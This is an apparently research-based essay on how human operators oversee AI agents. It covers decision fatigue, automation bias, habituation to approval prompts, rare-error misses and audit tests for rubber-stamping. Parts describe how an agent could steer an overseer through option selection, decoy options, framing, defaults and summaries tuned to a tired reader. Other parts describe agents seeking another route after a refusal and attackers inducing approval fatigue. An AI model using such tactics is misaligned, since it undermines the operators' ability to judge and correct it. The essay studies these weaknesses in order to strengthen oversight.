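The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from a study of Israeli parole boards by Danziger and colleagues (2011). As *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises it, prisoners heard early in the day had significantly better chances of a favourable decision, and the chances returned to their early-morning level after lunch. The usual interpretation is that tired judges default to leaving things as they are. In medicine, Linder and colleagues found that doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on. Prescribing may be an easier way to end an appointment than explaining why the patient doesn't need antibiotics.

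*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. The largest data set it describes contains 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. Analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb.

The parole study drew a lot of criticism, mostly that it overestimated the effect. According to Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, an unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges had mixed results. Andersson and colleagues also argue that researchers in the field seldom specify in advance what effects fatigue should have, so they can present almost any pattern over the day as fatigue. Appointments also follow a schedule, and people with late appointments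 may differ from those with early ones.

In their own study, Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 phone calls and 174 nurses at a Swedish medical advice line. For each call, a nurse rates on a five-point scale how urgently the patient needs to see someone. The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, because that is the safe choice, and to fall back more often on their usual rating for that kind of complaint.

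Shifts overlapped in the early afternoon, so the study could compare nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started. The comparison was fair because the system gave both groups calls from the same pool of patients in nearly random order. The first group had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, and the second had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The study also compared calls taken just before a break with calls taken just after one.

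Neither comparison supported decision fatigue. In each test, the data were over 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because the analysis treated implausibly large effects as possible beforehand, so a tiny effect would count as evidence for no effect. The estimates are more useful. Nurses late in their shift gave ratings that were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.10. Andersson and colleagues had designed the study to detect a difference of 0.20, half the size of an effect in earlier research at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day. A very small effect in the predicted direction is still possible, but one large enough to matter to a manager is unlikely.

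Among the same calls, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because different patients call at different hours, for instance once local clinics have closed, though other researchers have interpreted this kind of pattern as fatigue.

The nurses' slow pace limits how far the study applies to an operator. Those near the end of their shift had handled about four calls an hour. At 24 requests an hour, an operator would have made 156 decisions in the same 6.5 hours, without the conversation that occupies a nurse during each call. The nurses also had software that guided them through the patient's symptoms. The study measured whether their ratings shifted, not whether they were right. It is good evidence that several hours of hard decisions don't reliably distort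 judgement, but it doesn't cover people who never have enough time for any one case, or those whose vigilance fades over a run of similar prompts.

Fatigue also can't explain why the tenants did worse with more issues. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai varied the order of the one-, three-, five- and seven-issue negotiations, and it made no detectable difference to the results. Seven issues were hard even for people who started with them. Giving operators more breaks because of the parole study would not reduce this problem, since an operator who must choose among 28 options on four objectives in two minutes still has 112 scores to consider after a break.

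## How the agent's recommendation becomes the operator's decision

An agent that has collected and scored the suppliers can also recommend one. An operator with two minutes to read 112 scores can then accept the recommendation without reading any of them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it.

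Deferring to the agent leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation, such as approving A because the agent suggested it when they would prefer B on reflection. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as a reliability score for B that is two years out of date.

### Following the computer against the instruments

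Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

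Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none. The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these errors.

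Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 against 83.68), because correct prompts helped them with the other 88 events. If people's error rates stayed the same, the aid would reduce the total number of correct responses once it failed on about one event in five.

Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. The same pilots said afterwards the alert alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people save effort where they can, work less hard when they share a task, and treat the computer as an authority.

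Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained automation bias mainly through attention. They linked it to complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little, and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A queue of recommendations creates this competition because time spent checking one leaves less for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but its size varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so the 65% from the cockpit can't be used to predict how often a purchasing operator would err.

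### Advice about values

The students could have found the right answer on their gauges. Moral dilemmas are closer to the trade-offs an operator settles, because no instrument shows the right answer.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people. Each participant read advice before answering. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice favoured pushing the stranger, whether it gave reasons, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". All the advice came from real ChatGPT answers, which had sometimes recommended pushing and sometimes recommended against it.

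| Source and form of the advice | Judged pushing right after advice to push | Judged pushing right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The advice changed the majority view, and neither the reasons nor the source significantly changed its effect. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome advice on a dilemma because it offers a way out, and justify following it afterwards. Participants who followed the advice found it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though the wording was identical and they gave ChatGPT less moral authority.

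The experiment probably overstates what would happen at work. It took about five minutes, nothing depended on the answer, and the analysis left out anyone who couldn't recall who had advised them or what the advice was. It also dates from May 2023 and used ChatGPT answers from December 2022. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice also changes how people judge later, without the adviser. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and another to argue for the best total outcome. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The two principles conflicted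 in only half of the dilemmas, so the researchers could score each person's attachment to each principle separately.

Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based score and 0.98 on the outcome-based score, with each group leaning toward the version it had talked to. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers, since the dilemmas were the same each time. A second experiment with 274 Americans added a group that never talked to a model. Relative to that group, the shifts were 0.77 and 0.67.

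Each person in the first experiment had about 49 exchanges, far more than an operator has over an order of ball bearings. A one-line recommendation may have much less effect, although the operator might read thousands of them. If an operator's values do drift toward the agent's, regret becomes a poor measure of the damage, because an operator who has come to care more about saving will see little wrong with having chosen A.

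In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a single counterargument from a language model. No comparison group read a human's counterargument, so the argument's content may have mattered more than its source.

### Why misplaced trust can last

People adjust how much they rely on an AI when they find out whether its answers and their own were right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people received recommendations from an AI while classifying reviews as positive or negative, or answering questions from a law school admission test. One participant stopped taking the AI's advice after it gave two wrong answers. Another switched to following the AI every time after making several mistakes alone.

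An operator choosing suppliers rarely gets this kind of correction. Suppose the operator approves A and the ball bearings arrive late. That was to be expected from A's reliability score of 3, and a company that cares enough about saving would still have been right to buy from A. The operator also never sees how the order from B would have gone. If a supplier with a score of 7 repeatedly delivered late, the operator could tell that the score was wrong, but delivery records can't show whether the operator misjudged how much reliability the company should give up for a lower price.

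A recommendation can also easily sway an operator who has no clear preference. Bansal and colleagues sampled 409 answers about how people had used the AI, and 13% described falling back on its recommendation when they couldn't decide. The questions in that study had correct answers, but it is normal to be unable to decide between incommensurable options. Recommendations may therefore have the most influence on the hard choices that gave the company a reason to involve a person.

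The recommendation may not reflect any stable priority either. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A company can test for this by renaming and reordering the suppliers and asking again. If the agent switches from supplier A to supplier B, its first recommendation gave the operator no reason to choose A.

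### Influencing the choice without recommending anything

The agent can steer the operator without naming a favourite, because it decides what the operator sees. Suppose it ranks suppliers A, B and D by a weighted score of saving and reliability, then drops the lowest. If the weight on saving is between 1/2 and 2/3, D comes last, and the earlier buyer who would have chosen D never sees it.

Including a bad option can also influence the operator's choice. Suppose the agent presents options A, B and C, and B beats C on both objectives but A does not. Showing C gives the operator an easy argument for B that has nothing to do with how B compares with A. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect. An agent that discards dominated options such as C avoids this version of it.

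The order of the options matters if the operator stops reading early. An operator who works down a list of 28 suppliers and takes the first acceptable one will choose differently if the agent sorts by savings rather than by reliability. Sorting by a weighted score brings back the weights that the design was supposed to avoid.

A default, the option that goes ahead unless someone changes it, can decide cases that the operator does not reach in time. In the earlier queue with 24 requests an hour, 61% of answers took longer than five minutes. If the agent buys from A after five minutes without an answer, and the operator still works through every request, the agent will have bought from A in all of those cases before the operator decides. Skipping expired requests would shorten the queue and reduce that share, but the agent would still have settled the skipped ones.

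Wording can change how large a difference looks without changing any facts. Suppose the order has a budget of £100,000, and option A costs £92,000 while option B costs £95,000. The agent can accurately write that A saves 60% more of the budget than B, or that A costs about 3% less. Operators who read the first description will probably find A more tempting than those who read the second.

Experimental evidence suggests that selecting the information people see changes their decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people made decisions with an AI recommendation and analyses written by a language model. An algorithm that chose which analyses to show made them more accurate and better at judging when to rely on the AI. The algorithm's group also did better than other groups given the same number of rounds with the model, mainly because of which analyses it had seen. This algorithm was built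 to help, but an agent could use the same kind of selection to make the option it prefers look better.

Operators can't inspect everything the agent did, so they have to rely on some summary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that experienced programmers treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. A purchasing operator who reads only the summary of A and B is in a similar position, and can't object to how the agent chose or described them.

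### When following the agent is reasonable

An operator in a hurry may do better to defer to an agent that predicts their considered choices well. In the earlier calculation with three objectives, an operator who looked only at saving contradicted their own weighted judgement in about 35% of the pairs that reached them. If the agent matched that judgement 80% of the time, following it would cut that rate to 20%.

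This argument is correct, but it depends on knowing how well the agent predicts the operator's independent judgement, and ordinary records exaggerate that. Suppose the operator accepts the recommendation without thinking in 80% of cases and judges the other 20% independently, and the agent matches only 60% of those independent judgements. The record will show agreement in 92% of cases (80% plus 60% of the other 20%). A manager who mistakes this for 92% accuracy will trust the agent more, which gives the operator even less reason to judge independently.

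A fair test needs cases that the operator has judged without seeing the recommendation. At two minutes each, 100 cases take three hours and twenty minutes. If the agent matches the operator on 80 of them, its true rate of agreement plausibly lies between about 71% and 87%. The operator should judge these cases without time pressure, or the test will measure how well the agent imitates the operator's shortcuts. The company would have to repeat the test when its priorities change, and watch for the drift in values that Lyu and colleagues observed.

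Deference to the agent is harder to defend when the options are incommensurable, because even a good prediction could not identify supplier A or supplier B as the right choice. Following the agent does no harm in a single case, since either supplier is acceptable, but the effects of consistently favoring A accumulate. The company might accept one late delivery but object to a hundred, and nobody will have decided to accept that many.

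People also reject good advice from algorithms, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Krügel and colleagues report that some studies find aversion, others a preference for algorithmic advice, and others neither. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, whether or not one had. In complex scenarios, they still preferred the AI's judgements, mostly without realising that an AI had made them.

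Aversion to an agent's advice won't reliably cancel out automation bias, because people may reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. An operator who catches one wrong delivery date may start ignoring all of the agent's recommendations, even if the agent predicts their priorities well. Another operator who never catches a mistake may accept every recommendation, even if the agent predicts their priorities badly. If a company averages the two operators' rates of disagreement, the result might look healthy even though neither operator disagrees in the right cases.

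### Making the operator think first

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. The obvious remedy is to make the operator decide first. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, the use of procedures that make people think before they can accept a recommendation.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the first design, participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.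 Comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or worked without the AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation followed it 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Without the AI, 49% found it, so forcing removed less than half of the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions.

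Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Since the AI was right for three quarters of the meals, these figures imply that people did slightly worse on those meals with forcing (about 67%) than without it (72%). Their extra independence led them to reject some good suggestions. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from forcing.

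Adding even a few seconds to each decision can cause long delays when requests queue. At 24 requests an hour, adding a 30-second wait to each two-minute judgement raises utilisation from 80% to 100%, and the backlog keeps growing. If the operator decides first and then takes 20 seconds to compare the answer with the agent's, utilisation is 93% and the average time to a decision rises from ten minutes to 35. The wait adds less time if the operator uses it to think. Showing advice only on request adds almost no time, but an operator under pressure can request it for every decision.

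A stricter version requires the operator to write down a reason. None of the three designs that Buçinca and colleagues reported did this, although others sometimes cite their experiment to support similar demands. At 40 words a minute, a 20-word reason takes half a minute to type, which is about as long as the wait. The reason may also prove little if Krügel and colleagues are right that people find justifications after they have followed the advice.

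Newer work makes cognitive forcing look less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was especially clear among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance, a particular danger for an operator who is already overloaded.

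### Explaining the recommendation, or leaving it out

Explaining an AI's recommendations did not make people more accurate on beer reviews in a study by Bansal and colleagues, although knowing why an agent recommends A should help an operator spot a bad reason. The study used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

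Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the admission test but raised it by five percentage points on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily see the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less. The researchers also tried explaining the alternative answer when the AI's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to agree with its low-confidence answers but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall.

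*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, that may account for the uneven results. They found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An operator can often check a supplier's score easily, for instance by opening its delivery record. But checking whether A's extra saving is worth its lateness takes as much effort as making the choice. Explanations should therefore help operators more with wrong scores than with wrong priorities, and they still take time to read.

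Another option is to give the operator information without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, describes earlier work in which people engaged more deeply with an AI's explanations when it made no recommendation, either before or after their own first decision. Operators then have no recommendation to defer to, but they lose the time it would save because they have to make the whole judgement themselves. The agent also still controls the order and wording of the information.

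The agent could instead state which priorities would justify choosing each supplier. For the original pair, it would write that A is the better buy if saving counts for more than 57% of the decision, and B if it counts for less. An operator can read this in a few seconds and compare it with the company's priorities. The evidence for this idea is indirect. *AI Watchdog* reports that people were better at checking and steering an AI's data analysis when it broke the work into goals and assumptions they could edit. The condition is also much harder to use when a third objective, product quality, is added. A then beats B only if three times the weight on saving exceeds four times the weight on reliability plus twice the weight on quality, and few operators could say whether their priorities meet that condition.

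## How approval becomes a habit

Automation bias can affect how an operator judges the first recommendation they see, but habituation takes repetition. Habituation is the weakening of a response as the same stimulus recurs, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. An operator who keeps seeing similar approval requests checks them less and less.

### Why checking declines

Suppose the purchasing operator starts by spending two minutes checking each recommendation, and would reject 3% of them. The operator then finds one to reject about every 33 checks, or every 67 minutes. If the agent improves until only 1% deserve rejection, finding one takes about three hours and twenty minutes. All the other checks end in approvals that the operator could have given without checking.

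Approving a request brings an immediate reward, because the agent gets back to work and the queue shrinks. Refusing makes work, because the agent may come back with a second request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, reports that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. Requests from the same agent also look alike, so an operator soon recognises the type without reading the details. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequences, or none that anyone traces back to it.

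Practitioners in the study said they gradually grew less careful, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore warns against reading repeated approvals as a preference. Software that uses past approvals to decide what to allow next could turn hurried approvals into a standing rule.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It adds that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce this fatigue deliberately.

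Some unread approvals have other causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went through automatically, typically because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Closer attention to each prompt alone wouldn't help either group, because the first deliberately switched prompts off and the second may already have read every word.

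### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% doesn't show that users became less careful, because a better agent makes fewer requests that deserve refusal.

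The 97% also leaves out the prompts that users had turned off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

Users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting, a far higher rate than for single prompts. Anthropic presents this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely, which may be right. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user can reject it over any one of them. If users had a 3% chance of refusing each decision, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans containing 16 decisions. They could therefore be giving each decision in a plan as little care as they give a single prompt. Users may also reject a plan simply to ask for a revision, whereas they usually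 refuse a command because something is wrong with it.

People who approve fewer of an agent's individual steps may supervise it more in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of how people use the agent. Experienced users let it run without step-by-step approval more often than others did, but they also interrupted it more often. A company that looked only at approvals would miss this supervision.

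### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people read the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what behaviour the study measured.

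Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped the command. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is slightly above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Unless the vendor placed the command at random, testers who saw it late may have differed from the start. For example, they may have been people who click quickly and so get through more prompts. Testing the same people with several planted commands would show whether individuals became less careful, although catching the first would probably put them on guard for the next.

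The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage a project they cared about. This may have made them careless, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace most prompts with an automated filter, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be more useful than a larger sample of paid testers.

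Rubber-stamping is also harder to measure for trade-offs. A dangerous command should be rejected, so approving it counts as a failure, but an operator who approves supplier A over supplier B may have weighed them properly. The 13.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how many trade-offs operators judge. It does show that people can approve something plainly wrong while a prompt describing it is on the screen, and a reliability score of 3 is much less conspicuous than a command to destroy data.

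### Problems missed because they are rare

Doctors and web users faced this problem before people supervising AI agents did. Prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions, and browsers warn people about websites that may be unsafe. Many of these warnings turn out to be about harmless cases, so doctors and web users learn to dismiss them. But a doctor may also override an alert after considering the case, for instance because the patient has taken both drugs together for years, so the number of dismissed warnings doesn't show how often doctors click without reading.

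Research on visual search is more informative because the experimenters know which images contain the target people are looking for. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Participants in that study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

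Habituation comes from repetition, while the low-prevalence effect comes from the rarity of what people are looking for. An experimenter can separate the two by changing either the session length or the share of bad cases while keeping the other fixed. The tester study did neither, so a command planted after 50 safe prompts follows both more repetition and a longer run in which danger has looked rare.

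Rarity mostly changes how readily people report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (their criterion), by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things (their sensitivity) didn't reliably change. The 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

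The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because almost all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Operators seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker at work than in many laboratories, and it could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments without feedback in which people widened a category as its members became rarer. An operator who did the same would start objecting to suppliers that had seemed acceptable a month earlier.

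The effects of rarity and inattention have also become harder to separate. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct influence. If long runs of uneventful cases make people's minds wander, much of the harm from both rarity and habituation may come from mind wandering.

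Experts miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in the workflow then showed cancer. The 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part, missed 30% of the added cancers. Months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six. The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but one would expect them to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

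A rare kind of problem can be easy to miss even when problems in general are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, an operator who often catches wrong delivery dates could still overlook the one order that the agent placed twice.

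As an agent improves, people miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes but fewer mistakes in total. At the miss rates from 2005, people checking 10,000 cases would miss 350 of 5,000 targets at 50% prevalence and 30 of 100 targets at 1% prevalence.

For trade-offs, the equivalent of the rare target would be a recommendation that the operator would reject on reflection. Such recommendations may be common. If the agent matches the operator's considered choice 80% of the time, one recommendation in five differs from it. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grows as prevalence falls, so for an operator with a mediocre agent, repetition is probably a bigger risk than the rarity of bad recommendations.

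### Reviewers of agent-written code

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, provides the closest thing to a long record of individual reviewers outside the laboratory. AI agents submit proposed changes there, called pull requests, and people decide whether to accept them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months, and split each person's record into an early and a late period.

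Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code also fell, from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues checked other explanations. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits habituation better than a justified increase in trust, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

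The comments are weaker evidence than this suggests. Reviewers comment on code when they find something wrong with it, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Better agents would also explain why approval rose only for agent-written code. Reviewers were also far from rubber-stamping even in the late period, when nearly two thirds of reviews ended without an approval.

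### Why the approval rate proves little

Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. These three reviewers all refuse 30 requests, so all have an approval rate of 97%.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half of the bad requests | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 0.9 on average | 29.1 | 29.1 |

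The approval rate depends on how many requests are bad, how many of those the operator catches and how many good ones they refuse by mistake. A company that knows only the approval rate can't work out these three numbers. Setting a minimum number of refusals wouldn't help, because an operator can meet it by refusing at random.

Changes in the approval rate are a little more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how often people accept an agent's proposals as they tire. If cases reach the operator in random order and approvals climb through every shift, the mix of cases can't explain the climb. But the mix could explain it if, for example, suppliers send their worst offers in the morning. A steady rate doesn't rule out rubber-stamping, since an operator who approved everything from the first day would also have one.

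### Tests for trade-offs

A company can learn more by giving the operator test cases. In one kind, the agent offers suppliers B and C and recommends C, which it would normally discard because B dominates it. Unlike most trade-off requests, this one has a wrong answer.

Evans and colleagues proposed auditing mammogram screening with planted cases, and a company could audit purchase approvals the same way. They gave the planted cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official results. A purchasing system would likewise have to cancel the order if the operator approved C. At 24 requests an hour, two planted cases in an eight-hour day would be about 1% of requests. After ten days, an operator who had rejected C all 20 times could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%, so a week of tests is too little to judge any operator.

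Planting dominated options detects operators who approve without looking at any scores, but not those who take shortcuts. An operator who looks only at saving would still reject C every time.

A company also shouldn't expect the planted cases to cure the habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* had more success with planted targets followed by feedback, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the ones people were looking for, so operators might only get better at spotting supplier C.

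In a second test, the operator gets the same trade-off twice, some weeks apart, with the suppliers renamed and the agent recommending the other one. An operator who judges the case should choose the same supplier both times, while one who follows the agent chooses whichever it recommends. The test suits trade-offs because it doesn't require a right answer.

Some operators will change their minds for other reasons, especially when the suppliers are hard to compare. An operator who picks at random will follow both recommendations a quarter of the time and go against both a quarter of the time, so subtracting the second share from the first removes the random choices. Suppose that, out of 100 repeated cases, the operator picks the same supplier in 48, follows both recommendations in 46 and goes against both in six. The recommendation then determined the choice in about 40% of the cases, with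 a plausible range from 28% to 52%.

A single pair provides almost no evidence, as work on visual search also suggests. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites a finding that missing a target once barely changes the chance of missing it when the same display comes up again. The test also can't distinguish reflex from considered deference. An operator who studies A and B, finds them incommensurable and accepts the agent's suggestion will follow it both times. Because the agent has to recommend something it would not otherwise have recommended, operators should agree to such tests in advance, as the radiologists did.

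Decision times are easier to collect. They are most useful for showing that an operator did not read everything, because nobody can read 112 scores in four seconds. A long time is weaker evidence that they did. Among the GitHub reviewers, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to requests waiting longer for attention. Operators may also spend time on a case without thinking about it. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, participants took slightly longer over displays without a target when their minds were wandering. Comparing an operator's times across cases is more revealing. Someone who reads the scores should usually need longer for eight suppliers than for two, while someone who approves by reflex can answer both at the same speed.

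The company can also ask operators to explain their decisions afterwards. "A was cheaper" is a poor answer because the operator can read it off the approved order. The company learns more by asking what the operator gave up, such as which supplier was more reliable and by roughly how much. At 24 requests an hour, asking about one case in 20 would mean about ten questions a day, each within a few minutes of the decision. An operator may forget the scores of a case they judged properly, so wrong answers matter only if they are frequent. Operators who expect the question may also start memorising one score per case, so the company would have to vary what it asks.

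The agent's behaviour is worth testing too. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether its writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as users show signs of fatigue, which could mean the agent is adapting to weaker oversight or encouraging it. Shorter summaries could also be a sensible response to a tired reader. The company could investigate by giving a rested operator long and short versions of the same cases to see whether the short ones lead to different choices.

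## Who is responsible for a trade-off the operator approved but did not judge

Suppose a purchasing operator receives 60 requests an hour and needs two minutes to judge each one. The agent recommends supplier A for an order of ball bearings, and the operator approves it after four seconds. The bearings arrive three weeks late and a production line stops. The operator is the only person named on the purchase record.

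*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates causal, moral and role responsibility. The operator is causally responsible because the order could not go ahead without their approval, and responsible by role because approving orders is their job. It is harder to say whether the operator is also morally responsible and deserves blame.

### Knowledge, control and a real alternative

In *The responsibility gap*, a paper on machines that learn, Matthias (2004) uses a common standard under which a person is responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

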